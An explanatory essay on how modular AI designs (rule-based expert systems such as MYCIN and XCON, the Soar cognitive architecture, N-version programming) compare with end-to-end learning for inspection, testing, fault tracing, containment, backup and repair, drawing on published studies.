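# Modular architectures, end-to-end learning and safety by design in AI

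## What modules were supposed to do for safety

In engineering, a module is a part of a system with a defined job and a defined interface. The interface fixes what the module may pass to other parts, and in what form, so engineers can build, test and replace each part separately. For decades researchers built artificial intelligence this way. They wrote rules by hand, or connected a perception module to a planner and the planner to a module that carried out the plan. End-to-end learning displaced much of that work during the 2010s. In this approach, engineers train one system, usually a large neural network, to go from raw input to final output, and the system learns the steps in between instead of having a designer specify them.

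The change matters for safety because engineers had long counted on modules for safety by design, meaning safety that follows from how they build a system, as opposed to safety they add later by testing and correction. (The computer scientist Stuart Russell's call for AI that is safe by construction is a recent and ambitious version of the idea.)

*Trust by design* (Fettke and Reisig, 2026) divides a shop's refund software into six modules. One receives the customer's claim, one picks a staff member to decide it, one may swap that person for a colleague, one records the decision, and the last two tell the customer about an approval or a rejection. Only a customer, an article and the name of a staff member pass from the picking module to the deciding module, so whoever writes the deciding module need not know how the picking module works. An end-to-end version would be a network trained on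 past claims that takes in a claim and produces a reply, and a staff member's name would not have to appear at any point in between.

The hopes that engineers placed in modules come down to six safety properties:

1. Inspection: people can read what passes between the parts. An auditor can see which staff member has a claim before anyone decides it.
2. Part-by-part testing: a tester can feed the picking module ten thousand invented claims without running anything else.
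3. Fault tracing: when a customer gets the wrong reply, an engineer can follow the records back to the module where the error first appears.
4. Containment: a fault stays where it starts. If the module that sends rejections crashes, approvals still go out.
5. Independent backup: a second part can object or take over, and it does not fail for the same reasons as the first. A separately written program might recalculate every large refund and hold the payment if the sums differ.
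6. Local repair: when the shop moves from letters to text messages, a programmer rewrites the modules that inform customers and leaves the other four alone.

Fettke and Reisig go further and use the modules for proof. For each module they prove one small fact, for example that a claim with a decider always leads to an approval or a rejection. They then combine these facts to prove that the department eventually answers every claim. This is a toy case, which they offer as a case study and not yet as a theory, but it illustrates the hope behind modularity, that people can deduce how a whole system behaves from its parts and the connections between them.

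### What makes parts separable

Whether the parts of a system are separate depends on how they interact, not on how a diagram divides them. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions within its subsystems are strong and those between subsystems are weak, though not negligible.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room share a temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. In a table of the heat flow rates between each pair of cubicles, with the cubicles grouped by room, the large numbers all fall in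 square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε.

In the short run, each subsystem therefore behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperature. These are physical versions of containment and inspection, but the containment is temporary because the walls only slow the heat.

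Simon also gave a reason to expect nearly decomposable systems. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart each time he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only a little work. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus completes only 44 watches per million attempts, and by Simon's estimate he needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Complex things that evolve should therefore tend to have parts within parts. But Simon also wrote that vanishingly few of all thinkable systems are nearly decomposable, and that complex systems without this structure may largely escape our understanding. His theory doesn't guarantee that a trained network will divide into nearly independent parts, because nobody sets out to keep the couplings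 inside it weak.

Simon described which systems have separable parts, and the software engineer David Parnas asked how a designer should divide a system into modules. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) starts from a 1970 textbook that already presented independent testing of modules and the tracing of errors to specific ones as benefits of modular design. Like most writing on the subject, the textbook gave no rule for choosing the modules.

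Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program, which takes lines of text, rotates each one to put every word first in turn, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The obvious division follows the flowchart, with separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing, all of which work on the same tables in memory. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision from the rest. Only the storage module contains the details of how the characters are stored, and the other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of a line. If a programmer later decides to store the characters differently, every module in the flowchart division has to change, but only the storage module has to change in Parnas's. Parnas noted that the two programs might be identical once assembled. The divisions differ in how much a person must know to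 change or understand a module.

Parnas called the principle information hiding, and he broke it in his own design. He specified that his rotation module would produce its results in a particular order, which no other module needed, and he classed this as a design error. Most of the classic AI pipelines, such as those from sound to phonemes to words or from camera image to object list to driving plan, make each processing step a module. Parnas advised against dividing systems this way, so the claim that one module could be repaired without changing the others was always weaker than it looked in the diagrams.

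### The arithmetic of backup

Independent backup promises the most impressive numbers of the six. Suppose a control channel has a probability of 10⁻⁴ of failing in any given hour, or about one failure every fourteen months. Put a second channel beside it. If the two fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸,

or once in roughly 11,000 years. Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that hits both channels, such as a shared power supply or the same misreading of the requirements. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. With p for the failure probability of one channel and β for the shared fraction, the probability of losing both is

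βp + ((1 − β)p)² ≈ 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

That is about once in 114 years. Because one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, the pair is a hundred times more likely to fail than if failures were independent. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared term, so a third channel exposed to the same cause would barely help. The safety of a backup therefore depends mainly on β, which is much harder to measure than p.

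Software engineers hoped to get a β near zero by using separate programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. One proponent suggested ordering versions by mail from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 was comparing two separately written programs in its slat and flap controls.

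*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 values in each output with those of a trusted reference program.

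Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

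About half of the 45 faults turned up in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these shared faults to parts of the problem that were hard enough for people to make the same mistakes, rather than to the specification. Programs from both universities shared faults, and even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them. The experiment covers one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may improve reliability less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

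AI coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct programs, make it easy to produce extra versions. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the old specification to five such agents, using 23 models and asking for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Across a million inputs, there were 429 joint failures, compared with 115 expected, and programs by different agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

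Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible trios, and Ron and colleagues take this as strong support for the method. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of all the single-version failures. Without it, the starting figure would be about 173. Voting corrected errors when one program disagreed with the other two, but it could not correct mistakes that programs shared.

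### Why pipelines lost

Despite the safety benefits modules may have offered, AI researchers gave them up, mostly because modular systems performed worse. Errors accumulate along a pipeline. If five stages each get 95% of cases right, and no later stage can correct an earlier mistake, the whole pipeline gets 0.95⁵, or about 77%, right. Hand-designed interfaces between stages also discard information. A stage that must report one of a fixed set of categories drops any information that does not fit them, even if a later stage could have used it.

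Speech recognition shows both problems. Traditional recognisers turned sound into phonemes, the basic sound units of a language, then used a pronunciation dictionary to turn these into words. They had further hand-built components to handle noise and differences between speakers. If a system matched a mumbled vowel to the wrong phoneme, it could get the word wrong, although good systems reduced this risk by considering several candidates. In *Deep Speech*, Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) trained a network to recognise speech without a phoneme dictionary or even the concept of a phoneme. Its error rate of 16.0% on Switchboard, a widely used test, beat all previously published results.

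A year later, the same laboratory at the Chinese company Baidu used one approach for both English and Mandarin. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) credit much of the progress to faster computing, which cut experiments from weeks to days. The third advantage of end-to-end systems is that more recordings and more processors improve a trained network directly, while a hand-built stage improves only when somebody has a better idea. End-to-end networks also improved translation. Human raters found roughly 60% fewer errors on several language pairs with the network in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) than with Google's earlier phrase-based system.

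In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, turned this history into a general argument. He observes that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and always helps at first, but progress then levels off, because computation keeps getting cheaper and hand-built knowledge makes poor use of the extra computation. Breakthroughs come instead from general methods that turn computation into performance, above all search and learning. Sutton grants that knowledge and computation need not compete in principle, but working on one leaves researchers less time for the other. His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision.

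Sutton chose these fields himself, and each has a clear score to improve. He also acknowledges that vision networks keep some built-in structure, such as convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image), so the essay does not rule out every designed part. It does not discuss safety, but its advice is awkward for anyone who wants to inspect an AI system, because a human inspector would look for the simple ideas of objects, space and other agents that Sutton advises against building in. A tester could read phonemes, for example, even though they were a poor interface for accuracy.

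### Safe wholes and learned parts

Modular design has safety problems of its own, so it would be too simple to conclude that AI traded safety for performance. Nancy Leveson, the second author of the 1986 experiment, later argued that safety is a property of a whole system, never of its components. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the engines too early. The lander crashed even though its legs and software both met their specifications.

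Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, and testing each part separately cannot catch it because no part is faulty. One could also happen in the refund department. Staff must never decide their own claims, but one module picks who decides a claim and another may replace that person with a colleague. If the designer requires a check for this rule only in the first module, both modules will do what their descriptions require, and sooner or later an employee will approve their own refund. Fettke and Reisig put the check in both modules, but they could do so only because they had written the rule down for the department as a whole.

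Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, adds that safety depends on context in a way that reliability does not. A gun that fires every time is safe in an empty desert and dangerous in a crowded mall. She proposes starting from the hazards of the whole system, including the people and organisations around the machine, and designing controls against them. On this view, modules are still useful for tracing faults, though in the lander's case only after the spacecraft was lost. Investigators could explain the loss by comparing what each part did with what its specification required.

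The other difficulty arises when the parts themselves learn. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes how this affects the interfaces between parts. Engineers use machine learning precisely where they cannot write down the behaviour they want, so there is no full specification to check the part against. A learned model also mixes its inputs, so a change in the distribution of one input may shift the weight the model gives to all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

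Even an improvement to one module can make the whole system worse. Suppose one model uses a score from another, and the score has always run a little high. The model that uses the score will have adjusted to that during training, so if the team in charge of the score corrects it, the system as a whole may get worse. In software terms, the parts have syntactic modularity, since an engineer can swap one without rewriting the others, but not semantic modularity, since the swap can make the others wrong. Sculley and colleagues describe chains of models, each trained to correct the one before, that reach a deadlock in which improving any single model harms the result.

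Combining several models for safety has the same problem. Such groups often work well because their members make different mistakes, so a more accurate member can make the group less accurate if its remaining errors coincide more with those of the other members. This overlap in errors corresponds to β in the backup calculation, but with learned parts it can change whenever somebody retrains one of them.

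## Expert systems: MYCIN and XCON

Training fits learned parts to one another, so changing one can easily disrupt the others. Hand-written rules should be easier to keep separate, and engineers built the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s almost entirely from them. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as explicit statements, usually of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this", and a separate general-purpose program applies them.

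Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN during the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, first for blood infections and later also for meningitis. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker, used XCON to turn a customer's requirements into a full specification for a computer. MYCIN is the better test of inspection because its designers made explanation a goal. DEC kept changing its products and had to update XCON's rules to match, which makes XCON the better test of local repair.

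### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN's Rule 009 concludes, with a strength of 0.8, that an organism is *Neisseria* if it is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory dye test). *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the programmers wrote all the rules in the programming language LISP from a library of only 60 building blocks. Because there were so few blocks, the program could translate any rule into English by filling in templates.

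The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how far the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. Horvitz and Heckerman (2014), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty*, a paper that dates from the mid-1980s, give the original definition. If evidence E raises the probability of hypothesis H from p(H) to p(H|E), then

CF(H,E) = (p(H|E) − p(H)) / (1 − p(H)).

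A positive certainty factor in MYCIN was the share of the remaining doubt that a finding removed. A finding that raised the probability of a diagnosis from 20% to 60% removed 40 of the remaining 80 percentage points of doubt, so its certainty factor was 0.5. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x), so 0.8 and 0.5 gave 0.9.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals, a method called backward chaining. To identify an organism, it collected every rule that could conclude something about the organism's identity and tried them one after another. If a rule depended on something unknown, such as the organism's broad category, finding the category became a new goal with its own rules. If no rule could settle a goal, the program asked the doctor. It recorded this process in a history tree. Each node represented a goal and listed the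 questions asked, the rules tried and the reason each failed rule had failed.

Scott and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions already hold, since the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule concludes with a strength of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes *E. coli*. When the doctor types WHY again, the program moves one goal up the tree and explains that Rule 003 uses the category to identify the organism, by comparing it with the category's known members.

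Typing HOW moves down the tree instead. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism is facultative, it cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the doctor asks how it established the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

Few later AI systems have matched this kind of inspection. The explanation was a translation of the rule the program was using, so it could not be a plausible story composed afterwards. The facility also helped with tracing faults, which was its original purpose. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later account by the MYCIN team, it began as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in LISP. The team realised that an English version would partly justify each question to a doctor, and Randall Davis then developed WHY and HOW. In the team's later survey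 of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a program of this kind.

The same consultation also shows that MYCIN did little to contain errors. If Rule 027 is wrong about oxygen, the mistake passes into Rule 037 and then into Rule 003. MYCIN multiplied the strengths along such a chain, so 0.8 followed by 0.8 gave 0.64, but this only lowered its confidence without catching the error. The doctor was the independent backup and, being legally responsible for the treatment, needed to understand the advice.

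### A blind test against specialists

An early evaluation of MYCIN was hard to interpret, partly because the specialists who judged it knew which advice came from the program. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) removed that problem in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital, including at least one viral, one bacterial, one fungal and one tuberculous case. Each case had ten prescriptions: the treatment the patient had actually received, MYCIN's recommendation, and one each from five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

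The outside specialists found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of their ratings, compared with a mean of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable organism, whereas the student failed to three times. MYCIN also avoided prescribing unnecessary drugs. The hospital's doctors covered every treatable organism too, but in six cases they prescribed two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. In three cases, MYCIN's prescription did not win approval from a majority of the specialists. It prescribed penicillin alone in each case, and at least half of the specialists preferred two drugs.

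Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are very few. MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 and the best faculty member received 50, so a different verdict on a single patient could have reversed their order. The reported statistical test shows that the ten prescribers did not all perform equally well, which isn't surprising with a student among them, but it does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. It is safer to conclude that MYCIN was about as good as they were at choosing drugs from a written case summary. Even that is notable, because it means MYCIN's designers did not have to give up accuracy on this narrow task to get readable rules.

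### What a printed rule left out

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and later built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982), he reports his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations of its rules could help a student. If the rules contained what the experts knew, teaching from them should have been easy, because MYCIN could already explain them.

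One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and can permanently blacken a child's teeth, but MYCIN had no record of this reason. A doctor who knows the reason also knows to break the rule when a child might otherwise die of an infection, because stained teeth are the lesser harm. MYCIN could print the rule on request, but it could not work out when an exception made sense.

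Other rules left out the strategy behind them. The "alcoholic rule" has five conditions: the patient has meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Only the last is the rule's medical clue. MYCIN checked conditions in order, so the opening ones made it establish meningitis before asking whether bacteria were the cause. The age condition kept it from asking about a child's drinking. All five look alike in the printed rule, and a doctor who typed WHY could not tell which were evidence and which controlled the program.

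About 40 of MYCIN's rules began with the same conditions. This is a bad design by Parnas's standard, because a single decision about the order of diagnosis was repeated in each of them instead of being kept inside one module. Some of the program's behaviour also had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it often considered a possibility first only because the rule for it had a lower number.

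Even complete information could be hard to use. One rule converts the amount of protein in the spinal fluid into certainty factors for four kinds of meningitis, with different numbers for each of five ranges. An expert summarized the rule for Clancey by saying that he thinks of a virus below 40 and of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis above 100. The program did not contain this principle, so a doctor new to MYCIN could read every number in the table and still not know whether it was safe to change one.

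Clancey set a demanding standard, since he wanted explanations that would teach a student to solve new cases. The people who wrote the rules believed that MYCIN performed well without the missing knowledge. A programmer can find out which rule produced a bad conclusion without knowing the chemistry of tetracycline, but needs to know what the rule is for in order to correct it. When Clancey reorganised MYCIN into a successor called NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours to unravel the rules with the people who had written them. Inspecting MYCIN gave a faithful account of what the program did, but very little about why that was the right thing to do.

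Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that by 1978 he and a colleague were already giving up the programmer's view of rules as "modular and independently changeable". They had come to think that people must design and maintain a knowledge base as a whole.

### When a new rule changes the old ones

Clancey's objections concern what people could understand. A mathematical reason also kept MYCIN's rules from being independent, and it would apply even if every rule were perfectly documented.

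The usual argument for rules was that a programmer could add or delete one without touching the others. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, first presented in 1986, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) showed that this argument mixes up two claims. They introduced the distinction between syntactic modularity, which means that the program still runs after such a change, and semantic modularity, which means that the remaining rules are still correct.

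Strict logical rules have both. "If A and B are parallel lines, then they do not intersect" is true whatever else is in the program. A rule with a certainty factor is different, because how much a piece of evidence should change a belief usually depends on what one already knows. Heckerman and Horvitz therefore write the certainty factor with a third term, e, for everything known when the new evidence arrives. Semantic modularity requires that

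CF(H,E,e) = CF(H,E,∅),

where ∅ stands for no prior evidence. In words, the evidence must count for the same amount whether it comes first or last. MYCIN stored one fixed number per rule, so it assumed this for every rule it had.

Heckerman and Horvitz use three urns to show how easily the assumption fails. The mixed urn holds one white ball and one black, the white urn two white, and the black urn two black. Somebody hands you an urn at random, and you draw a ball, put it back, and may draw again. Let H be the hypothesis that you have the mixed urn.

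Suppose you draw a black ball first. The chance of that is 1/2 from the mixed urn. If you have one of the other urns, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which also averages to 1/2. A black ball is equally likely whether H is true or false, so it tells you nothing about H. To get the certainty factor, Heckerman and Horvitz use the likelihood ratio λ, the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. When λ is at least 1,

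CF = (λ − 1)/λ.

Here λ = (1/2)/(1/2) = 1, so the certainty factor is 0.

Now suppose you have already drawn a white ball. This rules out the black urn, so if H is false you must have the white urn, and the chance of drawing a black ball is 0. A black ball would therefore prove that you have the mixed urn, making λ infinite and the certainty factor 1. The rule "if the ball is black, conclude that this is the mixed urn" needs a certainty factor of 0 in one situation and 1 in the other, but MYCIN's format allowed only one number per rule.

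Each ball goes back into the urn, so the draws don't influence one another. The problem comes from having three possible urns. "Not the mixed urn" then means either of the other two, and each draw changes how likely each of those is. Heckerman and Horvitz cite a general proof that the same problem arises whenever several pieces of evidence bear on three or more competing hypotheses. MYCIN normally faced this problem because it had to choose between four kinds of meningitis.

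The original definition of certainty factors is even more flawed, because it can give two equally strong pieces of evidence different numbers just because one came later. Horvitz and Heckerman consider a hypothesis with a prior probability of 1% and a finding that is 99 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The finding raises the probability to 50%, which gives a certainty factor of about 0.5. A second, independent finding of the same strength then raises the probability from 50% to 99%, which gives a certainty factor of 0.98.

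Rules also have trouble with competing explanations. *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), by Heckerman and Horvitz, illustrates this with a story from Kim and Pearl. A neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. On the drive home, Holmes hears a radio announcement of an earthquake. An earthquake had set off the alarm once before, so the alarm is now only weak evidence of a burglary. Rules can handle this if somebody writes a separate one for almost every combination of observations. For example, "phone call and no announcement" would give 0.8 for burglary, and "phone call and announcement" only 0.1. But if Holmes has to infer the earthquake from many small clues in a garbled broadcast, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of clues.

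They proposed influence diagrams instead, or the closely related belief networks. Each uncertain quantity becomes a node, with arrows from the things that influence it and a table of probabilities. The table for the alarm covers all four combinations of burglary and earthquake, so it includes the interaction that the rules could not express. A missing arrow means that one quantity does not directly influence another. For example, there is no arrow from burglary to the phone call, because a burglary affects the call only by setting off the alarm.

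Suppose Holmes then remembers that it is April Fools' Day, and that he played a prank on this neighbour a year ago. The expert adds a node for the date, draws an arrow from it to the phone call, and revises only the phone call's existing table. This is weaker than the promise that any rule can change freely, but it is achievable because the diagram shows which tables need another look. However, a table doubles in size with every extra yes-or-no influence, and the expert still has to draw the right arrows.

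This problem is consistent with MYCIN's good results in the blind test. Its builders had tried the meningitis rules together on several hundred cases, and rules can work well together even if no single number in them is correct in isolation. But the problem does undermine part-by-part testing, because such a rule is neither right nor wrong by itself. MYCIN's creators partly knew this. Heckerman and Horvitz note that Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, two of the project's leaders, admitted in their book that many of the rules lacked this kind of independence.

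### XCON and the cost of change

XCON was a commercial success. DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program to configure its VAX computers, and then turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who built the first version under the name R1. According to the university lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, the system had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and it saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

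Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 60 rules a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

Much of the change was unavoidable, because DEC kept releasing new products and a configuration program is of little use without the latest ones. But the structure of the rules made the work harder than necessary. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the maintenance of XCON a "nightmare". They explain that in large rule-based systems the job of each rule is usually not well specified, so people struggle to understand and modify the rules. Clancey had made the same complaint about MYCIN, but XCON had thousands of rules, and its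 maintainers had to keep up with DEC's product schedule.

DEC responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. The product knowledge had also become too complex for any one person to maintain, so the project found ways to group the rules into modules, which let each maintainer specialise in one area. Originally, the individual rules were supposed to be the modules. Programmers could always make a local repair by adding another rule, but as the rule base grew, DEC's staff found it increasingly hard to make a change and be confident that the rest was still right.

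The pace of change alone does not explain why XCON was hard to maintain. AT&T built a similar system, PROSE, for configuring telephone equipment, and some of its products changed almost as fast as DEC's. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes how the developers kept most of the product knowledge in one place, as descriptions of what counts as a valid configuration. The language used for these descriptions automatically flagged many inconsistencies, some before the program ran. Product experts could read the descriptions and correct misunderstandings. Wright and colleagues were reporting on their own product, and its early success is weak evidence of how maintainable it would be after seven years. Still, PROSE suggests that hand-written knowledge can be maintainable if its structure is explicit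 and the computer checks it.

### Why expert systems declined

Maintenance was also a problem for other expert systems, especially in fields where the facts change. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) write in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* that legislatures amend and repeal laws at irregular and unpredictable times, and that the difficulty of keeping legal expert systems up to date had limited their practical use.

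Cost was a separate obstacle, starting with the work of writing the rules. For MYCIN's meningitis rules, people had to draw on specialists' experience, published case reports and hundreds of patient records from three hospitals. Wright and colleagues say that the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", the slow work of getting knowledge out of experts and into a program, was especially serious for configuration systems. DEC could pay for a team of maintainers and a rewrite out of savings of $25 million a year, but a smaller firm with a smaller problem could not count on comparable savings. Faster computers did not make rules much cheaper to write, which fits Sutton's argument against hand-built knowledge.

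Expert systems would have been brittle even if labour had been free and the rule language perfect. A brittle system works well on the cases its designers had in mind but fails badly just outside them, often without warning. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) write in *Expert Systems* that programs built on knowledge articulated by experts mostly use canned problem-solving tactics and do not reason from first principles. Such a program has little to fall back on when a case does not fit its rules.

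Clancey gives an example from the San Francisco Bay Area, where cases of meningitis caused by the fungus Coccidioides unexpectedly appeared. People normally caught it by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds had carried the organism to these patients. A doctor could work this out from an understanding of how the disease spreads, but MYCIN had only its rules, which did not cover the case. Its explanation facility would not have revealed the missing rule, because a doctor who typed WHY and HOW throughout the consultation would have seen only the rules that the program used and the rules that failed.

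## Cognitive architectures: from Soar to LeCun's proposed design

MYCIN could not notice that a rule was missing or work out an answer without one. Researchers who wanted more general AI tried to supply both abilities by designing cognitive architectures. Each architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support every kind of thinking, from planning a route to following instructions, with only the knowledge changing from task to task.

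The two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures are ACT-R and Soar, which dates from the early 1980s. Laird, who had worked on Soar for 40 years, describes it in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022). Soar's working memory holds the current situation, including goals and sensor data. Three separate long-term memories hold skills (as if-then rules), facts, and snapshots of past situations.

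### How Soar makes a decision

Soar's basic unit of action is the operator, which is anything the program can choose to do, such as moving forward or looking up a fact. Separate rules propose an operator, compare it with the alternatives and carry it out. MYCIN's "alcoholic rule" mixed medical evidence with conditions that controlled the order of questions, and Soar's division is meant to keep such things apart. A robot that has to pick up a block would repeat this cycle:

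1. Input: data from the sensors enter working memory.
2. Elaboration: every rule that matches the situation fires, in parallel. One rule might add the fact that the block is close enough to pick up. Others propose operators, such as moving forward, or add preferences, for example that one operator is better than another or that Soar should reject a third.
3. Selection: when no more rules fire, a fixed procedure works through the preferences and picks one operator.
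4. Application: the rules for that operator change working memory, perhaps by writing a command for the motors.
5. Output: Soar sends the command, and the cycle starts again.

The cycle gets stuck when no rule proposes an operator, when the preferences do not settle which operator is best, or when no rule can carry out the operator Soar has selected. This is called an impasse. Soar responds by opening a substate, a separate workspace linked to the original problem, where the same cycle runs to work out what to do. For example, a robot with three doors and no preference among them can use a substate to simulate going through each one. If the cycle gets stuck there too, Soar opens another substate below.

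Soar then learns from the result through a process called chunking. It traces its reasoning back to the facts in the original situation that the answer depended on. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the answer becomes its action. The next time the robot faces the same choice, the rule fires and no impasse occurs.

### Written rules around learned ones

Soar lets programmers put firm limits on a learned part. Some of its rules carry numeric preferences, which Soar adjusts according to the rewards an operator brings. But Soar applies all other preferences first, and uses the numeric ones only to choose among the operators that remain. If a programmer writes a rule that rejects any movement into an obstacle, no amount of reward can make Soar select that movement. Soar also restricts substates, which have no direct connection to the sensors or motors. Every movement therefore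 has to pass through the top state, where other rules can monitor it.

The rule that rejects collisions reads the same working memory as the rules that propose movements, so it is not an independent backup. If the vision system misses a glass door, the door isn't in working memory and the safety rule never fires. Chunking has a related weakness. Its latest version ensures that a new rule is correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, but if that reasoning started from a false belief, the rule will repeat the error. Soar uses a new rule straight away, while ACT-R, whose main purpose is to model human behaviour, introduces new rules more cautiously. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) explains that a new ACT-R rule starts with a low score and displaces the old ones only after the program has learned it repeatedly.

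Local repair is easier in Soar than in MYCIN, but it still has risks. All of Soar's rules share one working memory, like the shared tables that Parnas warned against. A careful programmer can still hide a decision inside a single rule. In one of Laird's examples, one rule checks whether an object is within 8 inches and records that it is close enough to pick up, and the other rules test only for that record. If the robot gets a longer arm, the programmer changes only that distance. Adding a rule is riskier, because a new proposal can create a tie where Soar had only one option before. Soar at least detects a tie, whereas MYCIN would have combined its certainty factors without warning. But if the new rule comes with a mistaken preference, Soar will follow it.

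### TacAir-Soar

The largest Soar programs simulate military pilots. Researchers developed TacAir-Soar for training exercises between 1992 and 1997, and it has since grown to more than 8,000 rules, more than XCON had in 1987. Its pilots could fly all US tactical missions for fixed-wing aircraft, change missions and the chain of command during a flight, and communicate in standard military language. According to SoarTech, a company that develops Soar systems, TacAir-Soar flew every US fixed-wing aircraft in Synthetic Theater of War 1997 (STOW), an exercise that ran for 48 hours without a break.

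Suppose one of these pilots broke off an attack for no obvious reason. An engineer could trace the command to turn back to the operator that produced it, then to the preferences that favoured that operator, and then to the rules and facts behind those preferences. If the pilot was working in a substate, the states above it would show which larger task the turn belonged to. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands allowed this kind of tracing for a single piece of advice, and Soar's structure makes it possible for behaviour that unfolds over hours. Later versions of Soar also store a snapshot of the top state at every decision, which helps engineers reconstruct a mistake.

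STOW is good evidence that thousands of hand-written rules can work together for two days. It is weaker evidence about flying real aircraft, because a program in a simulator can avoid much of the work of recognising things in raw images. The simulated pilots were also competent only where somebody had given them knowledge. When Soar reaches an impasse, it can use a substate to reason about the gap, but the substate draws on the same long-term memories. If these contain nothing useful, the program remains stuck or makes an arbitrary choice.

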